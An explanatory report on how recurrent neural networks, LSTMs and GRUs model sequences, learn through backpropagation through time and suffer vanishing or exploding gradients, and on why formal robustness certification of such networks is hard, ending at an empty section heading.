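# Recurrent neural networks and LSTMs: how they model sequences and why their behaviour is hard to certify

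## What is a recurrent neural network, and what would it mean to certify one?

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for data that come in order, such as the words of a sentence or a patient's glucose readings through the day. It processes the items one at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next as a memory of what came before. Engineers use these networks to label, forecast and control, sometimes inside equipment that can injure people when it goes wrong. For such equipment, a good average score on past data gives little reassurance, and it would be better to have a proof that the outputs stay within stated limits for every input in some realistic range. Certification here means producing such a proof. It is hard for neural networks in general and harder for recurrent ones because of their memory.

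### From a fixed input to a sequence

The simplest neural networks, called feedforward networks, pass a fixed-length list of numbers through a series of layers and output another fixed-length list. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give an example small enough to check by hand, a two-layer network that computes the larger of two numbers using the identity $\max(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$.

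Sequences don't fit this format well. One can cut a sequence into windows of, say, nine items and feed each window in as a single list, but the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman described several problems with this in *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990). The window has to be as long as the longest pattern anyone expects, and something outside the network has to hold the data until the window is ready. Worse, the same pattern becomes a different input if it occurs slightly later. Elman's example was the pair 011100000 and 000111000. A person sees three ones in a row in both, but the two lists have a one in the same position only once. A network can be trained to treat these two alike, but that training does not generalise to new patterns.

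Documents, medical records and videos rarely fit into a fixed-length vector. The textbook chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that each is a sequence of varying length whose individual items do fit. A network can therefore process the items one at a time, provided that it carries some information from one item to the next.

### The recurrent update

In its basic form a recurrent network consists of two equations, an update and a readout:

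$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b), \qquad y_t = W_y h_t + c.$$

Here $t$ counts the time steps and $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, for instance a glucose reading and the insulin dose at that time. The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state, the network's memory after step $t$. It is called "hidden" because only the inputs and outputs are visible from outside. The starting state $h_0$ is usually all zeros. The matrix $W_h$ controls how the previous hidden state affects the new one, $W_x$ controls how the current input affects it, $b$ is the bias, and $\sigma$ is the designer's choice of activation function. The readout multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix $W_y$ and adds a bias $c$ to give the output $y_t$. For classification, a final function usually turns $y_t$ into probabilities.

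The matrices and biases carry no subscript $t$ because every step uses the same ones, while the hidden state and the output change from step to step. This is called weight sharing. A network with 64 numbers in its hidden state and two in its input needs 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 + 64 = 4,288 trained numbers for its update, whether the sequence has ten items or ten thousand. The design also puts no limit on how far back the memory can reach, so in principle the hidden state can hold information from the beginning of the sequence (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

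Recurrent networks commonly use three activation functions. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, so it can act as a soft switch. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like these, each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many steps the network ran. The choice of function also matters for proofs. Tanh and the sigmoid keep every entry of the hidden state within fixed bounds, but their curves are harder to reason about than the two straight pieces of ReLU. ReLU has no upper bound, so a hidden state computed with it can grow without limit.

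A network with a single number as its hidden state is enough to show the memory at work. Let

$$h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

and feed it the inputs 1, 0, 0. The first state is tanh(1), about 0.76. The second is tanh(0.38), about 0.36, and the third is tanh(0.18), about 0.18. The initial 1 is still there after two steps of silence, at roughly a quarter of its first strength, and each further zero roughly halves what remains. Order matters too: the inputs 0, 0, 1 contain the same numbers and leave the state at 0.76.

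The fading comes from the weight of 0.5. With a weight of 2, the same inputs give states of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95. If more zeros follow, the state settles near 0.96 and stays there, so the effect of the 1 never fades.

For a sequence of known length one can write out the steps and get rid of the loop altogether. With three inputs, the final state of the first version is

$$h_3 = \tanh\big(0.5\tanh(0.5\tanh(x_1) + x_2) + x_3\big).$$

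This is an ordinary feedforward function of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. It has three layers with the same weights, and each layer takes a new input. Rewriting a recurrent network this way is called unrolling. Programmers do it to train the network, and many of the proof methods also rely on it. However, an unrolled network works for only one sequence length. A run of a thousand steps unrolls into a thousand layers, and for very long streams Jurafsky and Martin recommend cutting the sequence into manageable segments before training.

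### What the networks are asked to produce

The same two equations can be used for tasks that need different numbers of outputs. A spam filter needs one output per sequence, so it reads the whole message, ignores the intermediate outputs and bases its decision on the last hidden state. A program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech needs one output per step, as does a monitor that judges a patient's condition at every reading. A forecaster can also predict several steps ahead by using each prediction as its next input. Language models generate text this way, one word at a time. An error in an early prediction then becomes part of the input to all the later ones.

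A proof about the spam filter therefore has to cover a single decision, while a proof about the monitor has to cover every output in the sequence. For the forecaster, a proof has to cover a series of predictions that depends partly on the network's own earlier outputs, because they are fed back in as inputs.

### Origins

In 1986 the cognitive scientist Michael Jordan described a network that fed its outputs back in as a memory. Elman fed back the hidden units instead, copying their values at each step into "context units" that served as extra inputs at the next. The two equations above describe Elman's network. One of his first tests used a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. The other bits were random. With two hidden units, and after 600 passes through the stream, the network's prediction error dropped at every third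 bit and stayed high on the random ones. Networks proved much harder to train when they had to remember for longer. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, which adds a second memory vector with learned gates around it and could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Like Elman's network, the LSTM takes an old memory and a new input and produces a new memory, so the definitions that follow apply to both.

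### What a certificate is

Proving a network correct requires an exact definition of correct behaviour, and for many tasks nobody can write one. Bollig gives the example of a program that recognises animals in pictures. A full specification would have to state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could write that would hardly need the network. People who verify networks therefore settle for narrower properties that can be stated exactly, such as that a small change to a picture should not change its label, or that a loan decision should not depend on the applicant's sex. When a network models a physical process, some of these properties can come from the laws of that process. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton argue that a network in a safety-critical role must provably respect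 the science behind what it models. For glucose, that includes the rule that more insulin should never raise the predicted level.

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes it as a pair, a condition $\Phi$ on the input and a condition $\Psi$ on the output, and the network meets the specification if every input that satisfies $\Phi$ leads to an output that satisfies $\Psi$. A specification for a glucose forecaster might read: if every reading is off by at most 5 units, the predicted value moves by at most 10. In symbols, let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be a recorded series of $T$ readings, let $x'$ be any other series of the same length, and let $f$ be the network's prediction after the last reading. Then

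$$|x'_t - x_t| \le 5 \ \text{ for every } t = 1, \dots, T \quad \Longrightarrow \quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le 10.$$

The left side is $\Phi$ and the right side is $\Psi$. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, use a condition of this form for networks that estimate a battery's charge or a turbine engine's remaining life. The disturbance they consider is sensor noise.

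Properties of this type are called local robustness properties. They require that no change to the input smaller than a set size alters the decision. A classifier's decision is a label, but a forecaster's is a number, so its specification must set how much that number may change. "Local" means that the property covers only inputs near one particular input $x$, so a network that is robust near one input may not be robust near another.

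A certificate is a checked argument that a network meets a specification for every input in a stated set. The one-number network above, with its weight of 0.5, is small enough to certify by hand. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, and each can be off by up to 0.1. We can show that the final state changes by at most 0.16. Because tanh is an increasing function and the weight is positive, raising any input raises the final state, so the final state is highest when all three inputs are at their highest and lowest when they are all at their lowest. Inputs of 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a final state of about 0.32, and inputs of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1 give about 0.03. The infinitely many other allowed sequences give final states between these two values, which are both within 0.16 of the original 0.18.

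Two evaluations sufficed only because all the weights were positive. A trained network has thousands of weights of both signs, and its worst case can occur anywhere in the input region. Testing examples is not a reliable way to find it. Bollig changes the weights of the small network that computed a maximum and gets 3.049 for the pair (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). All three results are close to the larger number, but they don't show what happens on any other pair. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking software, singles out verification because it determines whether any input in a declared set can change the result.

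A program called a verifier searches for the proof. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists the possible results for a robustness question: the verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample (an allowed input that changes the decision), or returns an inconclusive result. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, regard these two qualities as the most important way to classify verifiers where safety is at stake. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "inconclusive" would be sound. A program that looked for counterexamples for a while and reported "proved" whenever it found none would confirm every true property, but also some false ones. A false "proved"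 is the more serious failure for safety, so most of the methods in later sections keep soundness and give up completeness when the computation gets too large.

Even a sound proof is about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the chip that runs the network rounds its results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1, so the order of additions alone can change a result. Szász and colleagues show that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and still fail to bound the deployed network's outputs.

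In aviation and medicine, "certification" commonly means an authority's permission to put a product into service. This report calls that permission "approval". Approval of an insulin pump covers the sensor, the motor, the alarms, the factory and the instructions for use, whereas a certificate covers one network and one specification. A certificate is only as useful as its specification. For example, a forecaster that always predicted the same value would fully satisfy the robustness condition above. A manufacturer might submit a certificate as evidence for approval, but neither implies the other.

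### A history without a fixed length

A feedforward network's design fixes the input length $T$ in the glucose specification, but a recurrent network's does not. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, and the prediction at midnight can depend on all of them and on those from earlier days. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to choose a horizon $T$, let each input vary within its own range, follow the set of possible hidden states from step to step and check the output at the end. The certificate holds only for those $T$ steps. Step $T + 1$ needs a separate argument because it belongs to a different unrolled function, one layer deeper. No choice of $T$ is large enough for a controller that should run indefinitely and meet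 a requirement such as "whenever the level passes the threshold, it soon drops back".

A proof about a recurrent network may have to account for the distant past as well as the last hundred readings. In the one-number network with a weight of 0.5, considering only the last hundred would nearly work, because older inputs have faded to almost nothing. With a weight of 2, it would fail. If one copy of that network receives only zeros and another receives a single 1 followed by a million zeros, their last million inputs are identical, but the first copy's state is 0 and the second's is 0.96.

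## How does a recurrent network learn across time, and what does an LSTM change?

A recurrent network gets its weights from training. The programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A program then calculates the gradient, a list of derivatives that show how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process thousands of times. This method, called gradient descent, works the same way for feedforward networks. In a recurrent network, however, the same weight acts at every time step, and its effect at step 1 may matter only at step 1,000. The gradient can still be computed exactly, but the part from distant steps tends to be far too small or far too large to learn from. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to address this problem.

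### Backpropagation through time

The method treats the unrolled network as an ordinary deep network. For example, the one-number network from the previous section, $h_t = \tanh(w\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with $w = 0.5$, again receives the inputs 1, 0 and 0. The target for the final state is 1, so the network has to retain its first input, and the loss is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 - 1)^2$.

The program first runs the network forward and stores every state: 0.762, 0.363 and 0.180. It then works backwards. Let $\delta_t$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the state $h_t$, which people often call the error at step $t$. At the last step it is $h_3 - 1 = -0.820$. To get from step $t$ to step $t-1$, the chain rule multiplies the error by the amount that $h_t$ moves when $h_{t-1}$ moves. That amount is $w(1 - h_t^2)$, because the slope of tanh at a point where its output is $h$ equals $1 - h^2$.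 So

$$\delta_2 = -0.820 \times 0.484 = -0.397, \qquad \delta_1 = -0.397 \times 0.434 = -0.172.$$

The program can now compute the derivative for the weight $w$, which occurs three times in the unrolled network. If the three copies were separate weights, the derivative for the copy at step $t$ would be $\delta_t(1-h_t^2)h_{t-1}$. This gives −0.288 at step 3, −0.262 at step 2 and zero at step 1, where the previous state is zero. Since the copies are one weight, the program adds these to get about −0.55. The minus sign means that a larger $w$ would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ rises to 0.555 and the final state rises from 0.180 to 0.218, a little closer to the target.

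This procedure is backpropagation through time. If the loss also depends on earlier outputs, the program adds each output's error to $\delta_t$ when it reaches that step. The stored states use memory in proportion to the sequence length, which is one reason to cut long streams into segments before training.

### Why the gradient vanishes or explodes

On its way from step 3 to step 1, the error shrank by a factor of 0.484 × 0.434, or about 0.21. Over $k$ steps there are $k$ such factors. When the hidden state is a vector, each factor becomes a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every entry of the new state with respect to every entry of the old one. For the basic recurrent network of the previous section,

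$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-k}} = J_t\,J_{t-1}\cdots J_{t-k+1}, \qquad J_i = \operatorname{diag}\big(\sigma'(a_i)\big)\,W_h,$$

where $a_i = W_h h_{i-1} + W_x x_i + b$ is the input to the activation function at step $i$, and $\operatorname{diag}(\sigma'(a_i))$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activation function.

The product of many similar factors can shrink or grow roughly exponentially with the number of factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.000027, so the gradient vanishes. If each factor is 1.1 instead, the product is about 13,800 and the gradient explodes.

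In the one-number network with a weight of 0.5, no factor can exceed 0.5, so after a hundred steps the error is less than $10^{-30}$ of its original size. With a weight of 2, the state stays near 0.96 after a single input of 1. Tanh is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.083, so each factor is about 0.17 and ten steps shrink the error to less than a ten-millionth of its original size. Almost no gradient gets back to the input, even though the state still reflects it. If the same network receives only zero inputs, its state stays at zero, where tanh has a slope of 1 and each factor is 2. Twenty steps then multiply the error by about a million. A tiny push away from zero sends the state to 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the direction of the push.

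This product also matters for certification, because it describes how far a small disturbance of the trained network's state at step $t-k$ moves its state at step $t$. Training uses the product's value along the sequences in the training data, whereas a proof of local robustness has to bound the effect of disturbances along every allowed sequence.

Hochreiter (1998), in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient*, set out an analysis that he had first given in his diploma thesis of 1991. He followed an error from one unit back to another over $q$ steps. The error can take many routes through the network, and each route multiplies it by $q$ weights and $q$ slopes. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so every factor is below 1 as long as all the weights are below 4 in size. For a network of $n$ units whose weights are all smaller than some $w_{\max} < 4/n$, he showed that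 the total factor is at most

$$n\left(\frac{n\,w_{\max}}{4}\right)^{q}.$$

With ten units and weights of at most 0.2, a typical starting range, this is less than 0.00001 after twenty steps. Using larger weights doesn't help, because they push the sigmoid towards its flat ends, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. Raising the learning rate doesn't help either, because it enlarges the contributions of recent and distant inputs alike, so the recent ones still dominate.

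Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, found that the difficulty is not only due to a poor choice of weights. They wanted a network that could store a bit of information for any length of time, keep it despite noise in later inputs, and learn to do so in reasonable time. A safe way to store a bit is to keep the state near an attractor, a state towards which its neighbours move, like 0.96 in the example above. If noise shifts the state slightly, it moves back towards the attractor. But this also shrinks the differences between nearby states, which are what the gradient measures. Bengio and colleagues proved that as long as the network holds a bit in this way, the derivative of the current state with respect to the original one goes to zero. Elsewhere the gradient may not vanish, but then noise grows as well and can push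 the state towards the wrong attractor. Their proof covers attractors that are single states or repeating cycles, and they left the chaotic case open.

Bengio and colleagues also tested this on a single tanh unit. Training could adjust the recurrent weight and the first three inputs. The remaining inputs, up to step 20, were noise, and the unit had to end with the right sign. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small. In a further test, where training could adjust only the inputs, success became extremely rare as the sequences grew longer. Simulated annealing, a gradient-free search method that tries random changes, handled all three of their test problems but took about ten times as much training as the other methods. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later found that drawing random weights until one set worked solved many of these problems faster than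 the methods Bengio and colleagues had tested. The problems were therefore very easy, which makes the failure of gradient descent on them more striking. Still, Bengio and colleagues did not conclude that training was impossible, and starting with short sequences helped a great deal on some tasks.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the analysis from one unit to many. Let $\gamma$ be the largest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for tanh and 0.25 for the sigmoid, and let $\|W_h\|$ be the norm of the recurrent matrix, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Then

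$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-k}}\right\| \le \big(\gamma\,\|W_h\|\big)^k.$$

If $\gamma\|W_h\|$ is below 1, the gradient must vanish. If it is above 1, the gradient can explode but need not, as the network with a weight of 2 shows. Pascanu and colleagues state the condition using the matrix's largest eigenvalue. That is correct for a network without an activation function, but their proof for the general case needs the norm, which can be larger. Keeping $\gamma\|W_h\|$ below 1 also guarantees contraction, so the same condition that helps prove stability makes distant inputs hard to learn from.

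### What gradient clipping cures

Exploding gradients can suddenly undo much of a network's training. Pascanu and colleagues plotted the loss for a one-unit network that had to reach a target value after 50 steps, and found wide, gentle regions with a steep wall running through them. When gradient descent reaches the wall, the gradient is so large that the update moves the weights far from their previous values.

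Their remedy was to limit the length of the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient and $\tau$ a threshold chosen in advance, the program checks whether $\|g\| \ge \tau$ and, if so, replaces $g$ with

$$\frac{\tau}{\|g\|}\,g.$$

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold to that threshold, without changing its direction. With a threshold of 5, for example, a gradient of (30, 40), whose length is 50, becomes (3, 4). Mikolov had earlier used a version that limits each entry separately, and the two work about equally well in practice. Pascanu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by looking at the average length of the gradient over many updates. In a test of predicting the next character of English text, clipping reduced the error on new text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. The error on the training text also fell, which suggests that clipping improved the training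 itself.

Clipping does nothing for a vanishing gradient, which is below any threshold. Another experiment from the same paper makes this clear. The network read a long stream of symbols in which one of two special symbols appeared near the beginning and another in the middle, and at the end it had to report which ones had come and in what order. Clipping raised the success rate on short streams. Beyond 20 steps, gradient descent failed with or without it. Pascanu and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss that discourages the error from changing length as it travels back:

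$$\Omega = \sum_k \left(\frac{\|\delta_{k+1} J_{k+1}\|}{\|\delta_{k+1}\|} - 1\right)^2,$$

where $\delta_{k+1}$ is the error at step $k+1$, written as a row vector. With both the penalty and clipping, the network solved the task every time for streams of up to 200 steps, and it also worked on streams twice as long as those in training. So a plain recurrent network can learn to bridge long gaps, at least on artificial tasks. The penalty does not always work, though: on a harder task that involved random permutations, only one attempt in eight succeeded. It also makes explosions more likely, because it moves the network away from its attractors, so it needs clipping alongside it.

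A vanishing gradient is also hard to diagnose. A training program can detect an exploding gradient by measuring its length, but this doesn't reveal a vanishing one, because recent steps keep the total gradient at a normal size. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) give two possible reasons for a near-zero derivative with respect to a distant input. The input may be irrelevant to the output, or the network may have failed to learn a connection that exists.

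### The LSTM cell

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started from a single unit connected to itself. At each step back in time, the error at this unit is multiplied by the slope of its activation function and by its recurrent weight. The error stays constant only if that product equals 1 at every step, which requires the activation function to be linear. The simplest choice is a unit that copies its old value with a weight of exactly 1. They called this the constant error carousel.

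Such a unit never loses what it stores, but it is hard to use. If it should store one input and ignore the next fifty, the same input weight has to let the first one in and keep the others out, so training pulls the weight in opposite directions. The output weight has a similar conflict, since it has to pass on the stored value when it is useful and keep it from disturbing other units otherwise. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added an input gate and an output gate, whose values depend on the current input and the rest of the network. A forget gate was added later and is now standard.

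With all three gates, the LSTM consists of six equations. Let $s$ be the sigmoid, and let $\odot$ mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= s(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= s(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= s(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + R_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{candidate}\\
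c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The candidate $\tilde c_t$ is the new content the cell could store, computed with the same equation as a plain recurrent network's update. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives. The four matrices $W$ act on the input, the four matrices $R$ act on the previous hidden state, and the vectors $b$ are biases. An LSTM's update therefore has four times as many trained parameters as that of a plain network of the same size. With 64 units and two inputs, it has 17,152 parameters instead of 4,288.

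The fifth equation makes the difference for learning. A plain network passes its whole memory through a matrix and a squashing function at every step. The LSTM scales its old cell state and adds something to it. If we follow the derivative along this direct path from one cell state to the next, the only factor is the forget gate, and over $k$ steps it is

$$f_t \odot f_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{t-k+1}.$$

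This product contains neither the recurrent matrix nor the slope of tanh. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 leaves about 37% of a stored value after 100 steps, and the gradient along the direct path shrinks by the same factor. A gate that stays at 0.9 leaves about 0.003%. To keep 37% over 1,000 steps, the gate must stay at 0.999. Over a day's 288 glucose readings, a gate of 0.99 leaves about 5.5%. An untrained gate with an input near zero has a value of about 0.5, which is far too low for long memories, so programmers often give the forget gate a positive bias at the start of training.

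The old cell state also affects the new one indirectly, through the old hidden state, which feeds into all three gates and the candidate. These indirect paths contain weight matrices and activation-function slopes. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left them out of the gradient calculation, and the error in the cell was exactly constant only with that shortcut. Today's programs usually compute the full gradient.

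The result of Bengio and colleagues, that a memory safe from noise must have a vanishing gradient, applies to networks that protect a memory by pulling the state back to an attractor. An LSTM cell with its forget gate near 1 hardly pulls its state back at all. Its input gate protects the memory by keeping noise out. This solves the learning problem but creates a problem for certification, since a sensor error that gets through the gate stays in the cell for as long as a correct reading would.

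### One cell, two steps

To see the equations at work, take a cell with a single number in each place and with gates that depend only on the input:

$$f_t = s(4 - 8x_t), \quad i_t = s(6x_t - 3), \quad o_t = s(1), \quad \tilde c_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t).$$

An input of 1 nearly closes the forget gate and opens the input gate, so the cell replaces its old content with the new. An input of 0 does the opposite. The cell starts with $c_0 = h_0 = 0$ and receives a 1, then a 0.

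| | Step 1 (input 1) | Step 2 (input 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Input gate | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Output gate | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Candidate | 0.762 | 0.223 |
| Cell state | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| Hidden state | 0.453 | 0.452 |

The cell state at step 2 is 0.982 × 0.725 + 0.047 × 0.223 ≈ 0.722, and almost all of it comes from the old value of 0.725. In the plain network with a weight of 0.5, the same input of 0 cut the state from 0.76 to 0.36.

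The LSTM preserves the gradient equally well. The gradient factor along the direct path from the first cell state to the second is the forget gate's value, 0.982. The indirect path, through the hidden state and the candidate, adds about 0.010, for a total of 0.992, compared with 0.434 in the plain network.

### The 1997 experiments

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber needed tasks that nobody could solve with a short memory. In one of them, the network read either $y, a_1, \dots, a_{p-1}, y$ or $x, a_1, \dots, a_{p-1}, x$ and had to predict each next symbol. The middle parts are identical, so the only way to predict the last symbol is to remember the first one for $p$ steps. They compared the LSTM with backpropagation through time and with real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), which carries the derivatives forward as it goes along and so doesn't have to store past states. A fourth competitor, Schmidhuber's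 neural sequence chunker, uses two networks and compresses the predictable stretches of a sequence. Hochreiter gives these results:

| Method | Delay $p$ | Successful trials | Training sequences before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTRL | 4 | 22% to 78%, depending on step size | 254,000 to 1,043,000 |
| RTRL | 10 | 0% | none within 5,000,000 |
| RTRL | 100 | 0% | none within 5,000,000 |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | none within 5,000,000 |
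| Sequence chunker | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

The training set had only these two sequences, so the task mainly tested memory. It also suited the chunker, because the middle part was always the same. When Hochreiter and Schmidhuber filled the middle with random symbols instead, the chunker failed and the LSTM still succeeded every time. In the hardest version, at least 1,000 random symbols came between the symbol the network had to remember and the prediction. The LSTM learned the task after about 49,000 training sequences when there were 1,000 different distracting symbols. With only 50, each of which came up more often, it needed about 203,000.

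Other tasks required the network to store exact numbers. In the adding problem, each sequence contained two marked numbers among many unmarked ones, and the network had to output a scaled version of their sum at the end. With sequences of at least 1,000 steps and a gap of at least 500 steps, an LSTM with 93 weights needed about 853,000 training sequences, after which it got about one in 2,560 new sequences wrong.

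These experiments all used artificial data, and the LSTM did not always perform best. Randomly guessing weights worked better on one of Bengio's problems. Guessing also quickly solved a 500-step parity task, in which the network must determine whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, while the LSTM with small initial weights did not solve it. In parity, remembering only some of the inputs is no better than remembering none, so the error signal can be useless to gradient descent even when the LSTM preserves it over time.

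### The forget gate and the gated recurrent unit

The 1997 LSTM cell had no forget gate. Its update was $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$, so it could add to its content but had no direct way to clear it. This caused no trouble in the experiments because the program set all states to zero before each new sequence. Data from a sensor that runs for months has no marked boundaries at which to do this. If a cell adds 0.1 at every step, it holds 100 after 1,000 steps. At that value tanh is almost flat, so the hidden state barely responds to new content in the cell. With a forget gate of 0.9, the same cell settles at 1.

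In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) made continuous-stream versions of benchmark problems on which the standard LSTM had outperformed other recurrent networks. The standard LSTM and the other networks all failed on these versions, but an LSTM with forget gates solved them easily. Forget gates give up part of the original idea, because they replace the fixed factor of 1 on the direct path with a learned number below 1.

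The hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, but the forget gate limits the cell state only if the gate's value stays clearly below 1. Each step adds at most 1 in size, so a cell that starts at zero can reach a size of $t$ after $t$ steps. A gate that never exceeds 0.99 keeps the cell's size below 100. Proving something about an LSTM over unlimited time therefore requires finding a bound for the cell state first.

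Cho and colleagues later proposed a simpler design, the gated recurrent unit or GRU. It has no separate cell state and only two gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= s(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{update gate}\\
r_t &= s(W_r x_t + R_r h_{t-1} + b_r) && \text{reset gate}\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh\big(W_c x_t + R_c (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_c\big) && \text{candidate}\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t && \text{hidden state}
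\end{aligned}
$$

In a GRU, the update gate replaces both the input gate and the forget gate, so the unit can write new content only to the extent that it erases the old. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Along the direct path, the gradient is multiplied by $1 - z_t$ at each step. Because the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, which lies between −1 and 1, a state that starts in that range stays there. A GRU's state update also has a quarter fewer parameters than that of an LSTM with the same number of units.

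### Which parts of the LSTM matter

By 2015 the standard LSTM had gained several additions, and nobody had systematically checked which were worth having. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared it with eight variants that each differed from it in one respect. Their standard version also had peephole connections, extra weights that let the gates read the cell state directly. The tasks were to classify short frames of speech into 61 sounds, transcribe handwriting from pen movements, and predict the next notes in Bach chorales. A variant can perform badly merely because its settings suit it poorly, so they tried 200 random combinations of settings for each of the nine versions on each task. The 5,400 training runs took almost 15 years of processor time. The table compares the best tenth of the runs for each variant with the best tenth for the standard LSTM. "Same" means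 no statistically significant difference.

| Change to the standard LSTM | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | worse | worse | worse |
| No tanh on the cell's output | worse | worse | worse |
| No input gate | worse | worse | same |
| No output gate | worse | worse | same |
| No tanh on the candidate | worse | worse | same |
| Forget gate set to 1 minus the input gate | same | same | same |
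| No peephole connections | same | same | same |
| Gates also read the previous gate values | same | same | worse |

No variant was significantly better than the standard design. The two most important parts of that design were the forget gate, which the original LSTM lacked, and the tanh in the last equation. Greff and colleagues suspect that without the tanh, a growing cell state spreads through the network and destabilizes training. This would also explain why the GRU doesn't need such a function, since its state cannot grow. Linking the forget gate to the input gate, as the GRU does, did not measurably hurt performance.

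The choice of step size mattered much more than most of these details. It accounted for over two thirds of the variation in test results on every task. The best step size hardly depended on the size of the network, so one can find it on a small network and then use it to train a large one. The study provides less evidence about long memory. The speech recordings averaged about 304 frames and the chorales 61 steps, and neither task requires a network to remember a particular item across hundreds of steps, unlike the 1997 tasks.

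### What an LSTM does not fix

Training still has to go through the sequence one step at a time. Every gate at step $t$ depends on the hidden state from step $t-1$, so a sequence of 10,000 items takes 10,000 consecutive updates, then as many again in the backward pass. A graphics processor can handle many sequences in parallel, but it must process the steps within each one in order. Some newer designs, including state-space models, remove this dependence.

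The memory is also finite. A 64-unit LSTM has 64 numbers in its cell state and 64 in its hidden state, whether it has read an hour of glucose values or a year's 105,120. It has to discard nearly everything, and it learns to keep what lowered the loss on the training data. LSTMs are also poor at counting steps exactly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber warned that networks trained by gradient descent cannot in practice tell whether a signal came 99 or 100 steps ago, though they can easily tell 3 steps from 11.

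Gradients can still explode. The forget gate can never exceed 1, but the indirect paths have no such limit. If the 0.5 in the worked cell's candidate were 5 and the input gate were fully open, the path through the hidden state would contribute 5 × 0.731, or about 3.7, near a state of zero. Added to the forget gate's 0.98, this would make an error grow more than fourfold per step. *FlashRNN* (2024), which describes a library for training recurrent networks quickly on modern hardware, explains that training usually places no limit on the size of the recurrent weights, but that this rarely causes trouble in practice. As a precaution, after every time step the library can clip the part of the gradient that passes through the recurrent matrix, though this makes the gradient somewhat less accurate. Greff and colleagues found that limiting gradients to the range from −1 to 1 worsened their speech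 results, though they thought the range may have been too narrow.

Gradient clipping limits the size of each training update but not the size of the final weights, so a trained LSTM may still magnify small differences between two input sequences from one time step to the next.

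## How are recurrent networks used on time series, and where do they stand now?

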